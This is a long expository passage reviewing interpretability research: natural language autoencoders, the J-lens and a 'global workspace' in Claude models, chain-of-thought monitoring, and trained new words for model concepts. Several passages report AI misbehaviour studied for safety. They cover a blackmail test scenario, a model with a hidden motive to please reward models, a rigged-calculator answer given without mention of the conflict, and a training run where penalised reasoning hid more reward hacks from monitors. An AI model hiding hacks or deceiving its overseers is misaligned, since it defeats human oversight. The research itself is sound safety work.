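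Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and training on reconstruction rewards the verbalizer for using the activation, which training on question answering may not do. But the problem remains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of whether descriptions are informative. In the auditing game, the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it may have known about the invented research from its own weights. This hardly matters for the game, because that knowledge would have come from the target. But the description would then show only that the target had learned about the flaws, not whether it was thinking of them when it added the chocolate.

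Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer the best reply so far. Mossing also worked on the original method. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. A verbalizer that only copied the text would not have this effect. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for the warm start, so the verbalizer may instead have learned from them to draw inferences that Qwen doesn't make.

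Bazzani and Mossing also cite a discouraging result on the third test of tracking, whether a description identifies what drives behaviour. In one study, several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than a reader with only the transcript at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's answer.

### Better training and careful reading

Several groups have tried to make the descriptions more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a language model could confirm from the text or its likely continuations. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague, which avoids errors without adding information. Using it only in a short final phase made claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere. They also found that longer training can make an NLA worse for auditing. Descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics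 problems improved early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept getting better.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task so that the verbalizer is rewarded for partial information. They also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and have it remove the noise. Suppose a true description narrows an activation down to two possibilities that point in opposite directions. Under the usual training, the reconstructor can't make a useful single guess because the two average to zero, so the verbalizer gets no reward for the description. With the noisy copy, the description helps the reconstructor rule out everything else, and the copy helps it choose between the two. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% under the usual training, and the descriptions were about as useful.

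Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and a separate model to answer questions about the reconstructed text. People can read the reconstructed text and see where an answer came from. This method suits questions about the input better than questions about what the model under study has added to it, which are usually the reason for examining its activations.

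Until training improves, much depends on how people read the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read for themes and put little weight on single details. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens, because in their data true claims recurred more often than false ones. They check claims about the text against the text itself, and look for independent evidence before accepting claims about the model's reasoning.

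In one case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Some of the descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Earlier descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out an answer before using the tool. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of features' effects confirmed that Claude's earlier result had influenced the answer more than the tool's result had.

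Reading for recurring themes can miss a dangerous detail that appears only once. The absence of an incriminating description is also weak evidence of innocence, as the blackmail scenario showed, and Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could take it as proof.

Describing every activation in a transcript also requires generating a lot of text. An NLA can write about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript could take five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mostly at the first token of the model's answer.

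## The part of a model's processing that it can put into words

A verbalizer describes another model's activations, but people can also ask a model how it reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic checked one such explanation by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out only its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a final 5, the answer has to be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

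Claude wasn't necessarily hiding anything. It had presumably learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do them by whatever method training found, as did the small network that adds with angles. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the mismatch to experiments in which people give fictitious reasons for their choices. They add that people can report some of their thinking accurately, mainly the slow, step-by-step kind. The same could be true of a model, in which case it would help to know which of its activations it can put into words.

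### The average effect on later words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some later point, whatever the text is about. Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes very slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at one layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the stream at the last layer, at the same token or any later one. The researchers averaged this table over token positions in a thousand prompts:

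J = average of (change in the final stream at position t′ ÷ change in this layer's stream at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h from that layer, they compute

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

where U is the model's own last step, a table with one row per token, and norm rescales the numbers. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The averaging matters because the effect of pushing the activation towards "spider" depends on the context. The push makes "8" more likely in a question about how many legs an animal has, and might make "web" more likely in a text about gardens. Averaging over a thousand prompts should mostly cancel these particular effects and leave a general tendency to say "spider".

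The older *logit lens*, one of the tools that helped investigators guess planted secrets, leaves out J and applies the last step directly to activations from the middle of the model. This assumes that every layer stores concepts in the same directions. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the last step scores "spider" by the first and "eight" by the second. If the later layers swap the two numbers, an activation of (0, 1) in the middle of the model becomes (1, 0) by the end. The logit lens gives "eight" for the middle activation, while the J-lens applies the swap first and gives "spider".

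*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) uses the name Michael Jordan to explain another advantage of the J-lens. A model that reads the name retrieves several facts about him, including that he played basketball, before it is clear which one will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up later, so a lens that counts effects on later words is more likely to find it. In the study's own comparisons, versions of the J-lens limited to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

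### A few words at a time

Multiplying U by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these directions may be able to reach every possible activation, and the space they span could include everything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations that a few of the directions can build:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no negative amounts and k usually at most 25

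This set isn't a subspace, because the sum of two of its points can lie outside it. In the earlier example of five directions in a plane, allowing one direction at a time gives five spokes, and adding equal steps along two neighbouring spokes gives a point in the gap between them.

The limit is 25 because measurements showed that beyond about that number, another J-lens direction typically improves the reconstruction of an activation no more than a random direction does. The lens gives readable words only from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, where it switches to the token the model is about to write. Within that range, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

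### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the lens, and Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then exchanged the amounts of two directions and left the rest of the activation alone:

new activation = h + (r − s) × v(Soccer) + (s − r) × v(Rugby)

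Here s and r are the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in h. Claude now answered "Rugby".

This is partly true by construction, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. A fairer test used concept vectors made without the lens. The researchers recorded the model's activation after the request "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average activation for a hundred other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder, and scaled both parts to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

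Claude can also keep a concept in the J-space while doing something else. When the team asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" ranked first in the lens's output partway through the word "crookedly". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied text contained no trace of either task. A concept appeared less often when the team told Claude to ignore it than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Claude's control may be weaker than this suggests, because just mentioning a concept sometimes worked almost as well as telling Claude to focus on it.

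### Steps on the way to an answer

More surprisingly, the model also reasons with these directions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's output for the middle layers included "spider", and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps made the answer that fit the new word the most likely one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

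Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers. The two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction simply contained some of "8" and so changed the answer without any reasoning. The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder, as before. The J-space part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, but it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space directions at their original values.

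The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers, where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more of the network's components read from and write to these directions than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some places.

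Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and confirmed the central claims. But on their questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the intermediates were too closely related to the answers, like France and Paris. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or because of mistakes in the replication. The evidence for silent reasoning in the J-space is strong for Claude but still patchy for other models.

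If a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted ten thousand unfinished tasks to ask for an ethical reflection, and trained the model only on the reflections. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered the model's dishonesty score when reporting on the work from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" from the trained model raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the original model had no effect. On a second honesty test, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

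### What continues without it

To find out which tasks don't need the J-space, the researchers gave Claude different tasks that depend on the same piece of information, then changed that information in the J-space. In one set of tasks, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, and in the other, they replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties.

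| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| State the length of the lines | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text at the same width | Breaks the line in about the right place | Breaks it in the same place |

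When Claude simply continued the passage, "Spanish" was still in the lens but had no effect on the continuation. The line length wasn't in the lens when Claude only had to break lines correctly, but it appeared when a question required it. So the lens can include words unrelated to what the model is doing and omit facts that the model is using.

The team then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions in a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Claude still judged sentiment and grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a given text about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step dropped to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became well below the standard of those from an intact Haiku 4.5,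 a smaller model.

Most of the model's processing therefore lies outside what it can readily report. As with natural language autoencoders, the share of variance doesn't measure the share of knowledge, and many of the sparse-autoencoder features outside the J-space concern syntax and bookkeeping. But the model must represent the line length somewhere to break the line, and reading its reportable concepts would not reveal this. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same way. An investigator can bring some hidden information into the J-space by asking the model about it, but must know what to ask.

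This also helps explain the example of adding 36 and 59. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything, the results of the steps, 21, 42 and 49, reach the top of the lens's ranking in that order. The lens does not show how Claude adds 4 and 17, and Claude may not have access to that either. Nanda draws a similar distinction between reading a computation's variables and reading its algorithm.

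### A workspace like the brain's

Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the best-known neural version of the theory. In an invited commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research" because it lets them test a version of their hypothesis by swapping its contents directly.

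Their main objection to an early draft was that it lacked evidence of *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. The Anthropic team responded with an experiment that replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the proportions of the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

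Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, since people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. But several of the 25 directions may belong to the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present in the lens at any time. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared after Claude had read only the first few. The lens was apparently showing a single category as many separate words.

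Another suggested experiment tested whether the J-space helps a model resist an automatic response. Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction from the earlier layers of the workspace made Claude answer with the forbidden concept about five times as often, but hardly changed its ability to name the concept on request.

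The comparison with the brain has limits. A transformer has no activity that sustains itself between inputs, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache think Claude has many of the ingredients that would indicate some degree of consciousness if consciousness is a kind of information processing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Nanda finds this the least interesting question about the study, because the J-space can help people understand models whether or not it resembles a brain.

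### Concepts without a token

The lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens listed "prompt" and "injection" separately, and a person had to recognise that together they name an attack that hides instructions in a text. A concept with no short name may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how its words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three.

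What people can read therefore depends partly on how engineers divided text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. When the model read puns, poems and crossword clues, Nanda's team found that the lens showed several tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it more often just praised eggs. This result is preliminary, since steering may simply have damaged the model. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar directions but no single token that would reveal them.

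In the October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the J++ lens, an improved version. The original lens gives all token positions equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mainly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words and borrows a change to the calculation from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. In the developers' tests, it found the hidden steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still a single linear map per layer that outputs single tokens, so it mostly reduces noise and doesn't extend the vocabulary.

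The J-lens may also be of little use on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and left open how the workspace depends on model size.

### Written reasoning as a record

Developers can follow a model's thinking more easily through its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer. People or other models can read it to look for misbehaviour. It can be better evidence than Claude's account of how it did its sum, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to get there. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote out the steps of school mathematics problems, it did some of the work in the text, so suppressing the J-space harmed its answers much less than when it had to answer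 directly.

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take in sequence before producing a token, which pushes it to write down intermediate results on hard problems. Nanda expects this pressure to weaken as models do more within a single pass, and does not think that monitoring written reasoning "will work forever". The change is already visible in Claude Mythos 5.2. Its greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its interpretability priorities.

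Training can also directly make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

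Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, and the total grew by the same 26%. There would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Some models can also control what they put in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet.

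The J-lens can sometimes show what a model's text leaves out. Opus 4.5 ignored the fabricated search results without comment, but the lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. The team also examined a model that, like the target of the auditing game, had learned a hidden motive to please flawed reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model's J-lens or in the logit lens.

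Showing that a word in the lens explains an action is harder. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of the scenario that tempts it to, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. Claude then mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Nanda points out that the removal may only have stopped Claude from writing such words, and that not writing "this is a test" may be enough to change what a model does next. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of what Claude silently recognised from the effect of what it wrote. Even after the removal, Claude refused in most runs on ethical grounds.

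Nanda would use the lens mainly to generate hypotheses at the start of an investigation, and expects many false alarms. The lens suits this use because it takes little compute. A lens made from 10 prompts works almost as well as one made from a thousand, and reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer and then the model's usual last step. The lens could become more important if developers build models that reason in vectors instead of text, because there would be no written record to compare its readings with. But Nanda warns that after a lot of training to reason this way, the vectors may drift away from the directions that correspond to human words.

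## New words for concepts that people lack

The J-lens can name a concept only if the concept has its own token, and natural language autoencoders are limited to existing English. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the vocabulary itself is the problem. Their premise is that people and models divide up the world differently, so a model has some concepts for which people have no word, and even a concept that both seem to share differs on close inspection.

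One example is a neuron that OpenAI described in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Researchers called it the "sentiment neuron", and the familiar name makes it easy to assume that the neuron follows the human idea of sentiment. A new name for the machine's version would remind people that they still have to find out what the neuron responds to.

A new word also needs a useful level of detail. A network's full list of weights is exact, but people can learn little from it, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to let them predict a move. Successful words fall between these extremes and combine with other words, as "house" does in "courthouse".

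Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. People could likewise do without the word "house" by describing one every time. So their claim is mostly that new words make communication more efficient, which is weaker than the paper's title suggests but easier to defend. They add that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that people can best learn concepts slightly beyond what they already know, like those the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

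### One trained word in a frozen model

A language model first looks up each token in a table that holds a row of numbers for it, the token's *embedding*. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add one row to this table and train nothing else. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. They used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and proceeded as follows:

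1. They copied the embedding of a word unrelated to the target behaviour, such as "accurate", as a starting point.
2. They took 700 questions and added "Give me a ___ answer" to each, with the new word in the blank.
3. For each question they collected a "chosen" answer that shows the behaviour, written by a stronger model under an instruction such as to flatter the user as much as possible, and a "rejected" answer of Gemma's usual kind.
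4. They adjusted the new embedding to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who tested the method independently, spell out the loss. In simplified notation:

gain of an answer = its log probability now − its log probability before training

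loss = −log σ(β × [gain of chosen − gain of rejected]) − log σ(β × gain of chosen)

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.2. Before training, both gains are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen answer gains 5 and the rejected one loses 5, the loss falls to 0.44. Without the second term, training could lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one fell faster.

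Hewitt and colleagues scored each word by how much of the distance to the training answers it covers:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training answers − usual score)

The last two columns of the table below show how well Gemma's own definitions and synonyms worked when the researchers used them in place of each word.

| Target behaviour | Starting word | Trained word | Long definition | Best synonym |
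|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | voluminous, 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | identical, 58% |
| Single sentences | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | single, 5% |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unparalleled, 33% |
| Refusals | single | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional, 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | tiny, 24% |

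The trained words clearly work, except the one for long answers. For four of five narrower concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, a new word did about as well as a full description of the concept. But people already had words for all of these behaviours, and a plain instruction may do just as well. In Park and colleagues' test on Mistral 7B, a word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap and one for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%. Adding the instructions used to produce the training answers to the prompt closed 94.8% for short answers and 85.7% for child-friendly ones.

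Two other words come closer to naming a concept of the model's own. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own answers and trained a word for the ones it scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" good ones. Given the second request, the model refused even to provide a tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

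The other word, "likely", stands for answers to which Google's Gemini model assigns a higher average probability than to a reference answer. Hewitt and colleagues trained the word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. Gemma's answers met the "likely" target 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead.

### Asking the model for a definition

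Gemma can sometimes define a new word it has learned, even though its training examples never included a definition. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among them. It also gave a pronunciation and said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", an etymology it had made up. But adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap to a single sentence. Gemma's lack answer to the tiramisu question, for example, was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

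*Plug-in evaluation* replaces the new word with a definition and measures the effect. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" *machine-only synonyms*, because they work as substitutes when given to models, though people see no connection in meaning. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a plain account of the work, adds that directly asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore describe what the new word means to Gemma better than the English phrase does. It may also be less alien than it sounds, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well give a short one too.

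Many of the other odd synonyms look like leftovers from the starting word. The word for overusing "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for wrong answers also started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The ordinary English word "accurate", which was the starting word for short answers, closes 27% of that gap. Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting word. "Lack" doesn't resemble its starting word, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

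To get longer definitions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into an instruction. On average, these instructions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the trained words and 25% for the first synonym Gemma gave. Gemini may have partly inferred the behaviour from the style of the replies rather than their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the overuse of "like", because Gemma used the word in its answers.

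A definition can also pass the test while being inaccurate. The training answers for "wrong" were factually incorrect, but the definition asks for unhelpful, truncated answers, often a single random word or a string of characters. It scored 127% because such answers are also not correct. Plug-in evaluation measures whether a definition has the intended effect. A fair test of meaning would also have to check for effects that the trained word doesn't have.

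A model can obey a word without recognising the concept it stands for. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained words on two small Qwen models and tested whether the models could tell which answers showed the concept. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ___ answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss. Words trained on questions about the concept, such as which of two answers contains more of it, passed for every model and concept, with one narrow miss among 18 runs. So people should train a new word in the way they plan to use it.

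### Learning a concept by conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people what new words for its concepts mean. In *agentic interpretability*, a model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and volunteers explanations to help the person understand the model. In one example, they imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles for a concept called "super_chess_37" and answer questions about it.

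To test what the person has learned, the researchers would use a function f that gives the true value of the concept for an input x and the model's output y:

c = f(x, y)

For example, c might be whether the model would rate an answer as good. After the conversation, the person sees new examples and predicts c. This applies the second test of tracking to a person, and a great advantage is that the model's explanations can be graded even if they are false. If the explanation is that the model favors flowery language, but it actually rewards length, people who believe the explanation will predict badly. When f is unavailable, Kim and colleagues would use practical results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

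The "likely" word would be a good one to test first, because Gemini can supply the right answer for any pair of texts. The trial would need a control group that studies the same examples without the conversation, since the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues showed that correct explanations can add no measurable benefit to practice.

The proposal does not yet include an experiment, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge several limits. It depends on a cooperative model, because a deceptive one could leave out the behaviour that matters. For high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals, they therefore recommend methods that inspect the model's internals. They do suggest questioning a suspect model while researchers ablate or amplify parts of it, so that its account has to fit what the intervention reveals. Even an honest model often can't accurately explain why it behaves as it does.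 Conversations also differ from person to person, which makes controlled comparisons difficult, and replacing the human pupils with language models would only partly help.

### Identified but not interpreted

Both proposals assume that people can learn the concepts in the end. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether models also use distinctions that no human concept fits. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

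X = M − H

and they call its members *xeno-representations*.

Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts in AI systems, but this is weak evidence that the systems have no concepts that people lack. A probe needs labels that people have chosen, and even when researchers search without labels, as with sparse autoencoders, they tend to judge the results by whether people can name them. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien life in such a large universe. The lack of unfamiliar concepts among the findings may reflect where people have looked more than what the systems have learned.

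Their most useful step is to separate *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers identify a representation when they can say where it is, detect it again in new contexts and predictably change the system's behaviour by intervening on it. They interpret it when they can say what distinction it encodes. A representation could pass the first and third tests of tracking without passing the second. Schut and colleagues were already in roughly this position with their chess vectors, which they could locate and illustrate but not describe.

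To find candidates for new words, Pierucci and colleagues would look for a structure that recurs across contexts, has a causal effect, and behaves consistently even though descriptions of it are weak or inconsistent. In one of their hypothetical examples, a feature responds to insincere promises, musical phrases that avoid the expected final chord, exceptions that change what a law means, and branches late in a program that change its output. People would probably call this "overturned expectations", but the model may be following a more precise rule that the phrase only approximates.

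Researchers would find such a feature on one set of data and test it on another, with the procedure fixed in advance. They would strengthen or remove it and compare the results with equally large changes along random directions, and check that the text stays fluent. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if the feature has its own effect ÷ probability of the results if any disturbance would do the same

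They would also map which other representations lie near the feature and which transformations leave it unchanged. After all this, they could have a detailed account of the feature and still not know what it means.

The third criterion is the weak point because descriptions can be inconsistent for ordinary reasons. The InceptionV1 neuron seemed to detect a strange mixture of cats and cars for six years, until Cammarata's team proposed that it detects V shapes. Othello-GPT's board representation would have looked odd to anyone who insisted on describing it in terms of black and white. A badly trained dictionary can also produce features that nobody can label because they mix several concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. All their examples are hypothetical.

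The possibility matters for safety because developers test for dangers they can name, such as deception and power-seeking. Those tests could miss anything else inside a model that drives its actions.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that some properties must lack a description. For example, a layer of three neurons that are each either on or off has 2³ = 8 possible states. A property, such as "the first neuron is on", includes some of these states and excludes the rest, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties.

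Now let activations take any value, so that there are infinitely many states. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings fit into one endless list: the first, the second, the third and so on. Give each description on the list a state of its own, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and define a new property by the rule

zᵢ has the new property exactly when description i does not apply to zᵢ

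The new property differs from every description on the list for at least one state, so none of them can match it. This is a version of Georg Cantor's proof that some infinities are larger than others. The argument applies to descriptions in English, mathematics and computer code.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and people could in principle describe any of the 2ᴺ properties by listing the states that have it. As Pierucci and colleagues note, the problem is then the length of the list. A layer of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁸¹⁹² states, and a list that long would not fit in the universe.

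The argument is valid, but it is based on counting possible properties, and nearly all of these are arbitrary collections of states that no network would use. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat whether trained models have xeno-representations as an empirical question.

The argument is even less relevant than they allow. A trained network is a file of finite size. "The states in which neuron 1383 is above 0.5" is a short and exact description, and similar descriptions exist for every distinction the network computes, if necessary with the whole file attached, so none of those distinctions is indescribable. Such a description may not help anyone understand the network, but the proof is only about whether a description exists. It would apply equally to a mercury thermometer, whose column can stand at infinitely many heights, and we don't conclude from this that thermometers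 have alien concepts.

### Whether people could learn them

The obvious reply to Pierucci and colleagues is that people acquire new concepts all the time. Their definition doesn't quite settle whether this counts against them, because it varies. In some places a xeno-representation is one for which no adequate human concept is available, and in others it is one that people are incapable of having. On the first reading, X shrinks whenever somebody learns one of its concepts. On the second, any concept that somebody manages to learn was never in X. Their hope of "eventual semantic understanding" makes sense only on the first reading.

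"Not nameable" is also a misleading way to put the stronger claim, because researchers can name anything they can locate, as "super_chess_37" shows. The important question is whether people can learn to apply the name correctly, and the test Kim and colleagues propose can answer it. Suppose "overturned expectations" predicts the hypothetical feature on 80% of new examples. If people who have studied the feature's examples reach 95%, they have learned the finer distinction, whether or not they can put it into words.

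Failure would be much harder to interpret, because the examples may be poor, the practice too short or the pupils badly chosen. Several controls would help:

- Train a small network on the same examples. If it learns the distinction, the examples contain enough information.
- Teach the same people an invented concept of similar complexity, to check that the lessons work at all.
- Give other people descriptions of increasing length. If their predictions keep improving, the concept is describable but unwieldy, which is the case for which Hewitt and colleagues want new words.

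Researchers could also train a new word for an unexplained feature, using answers that strongly activate the feature as the preferred examples and answers that don't as the rejected ones. They would then ask the model to define the word and test whether people can use the definition to predict when the feature activates. Repeating the test with a random direction in place of the feature would show how much of people's success came from the procedure itself.

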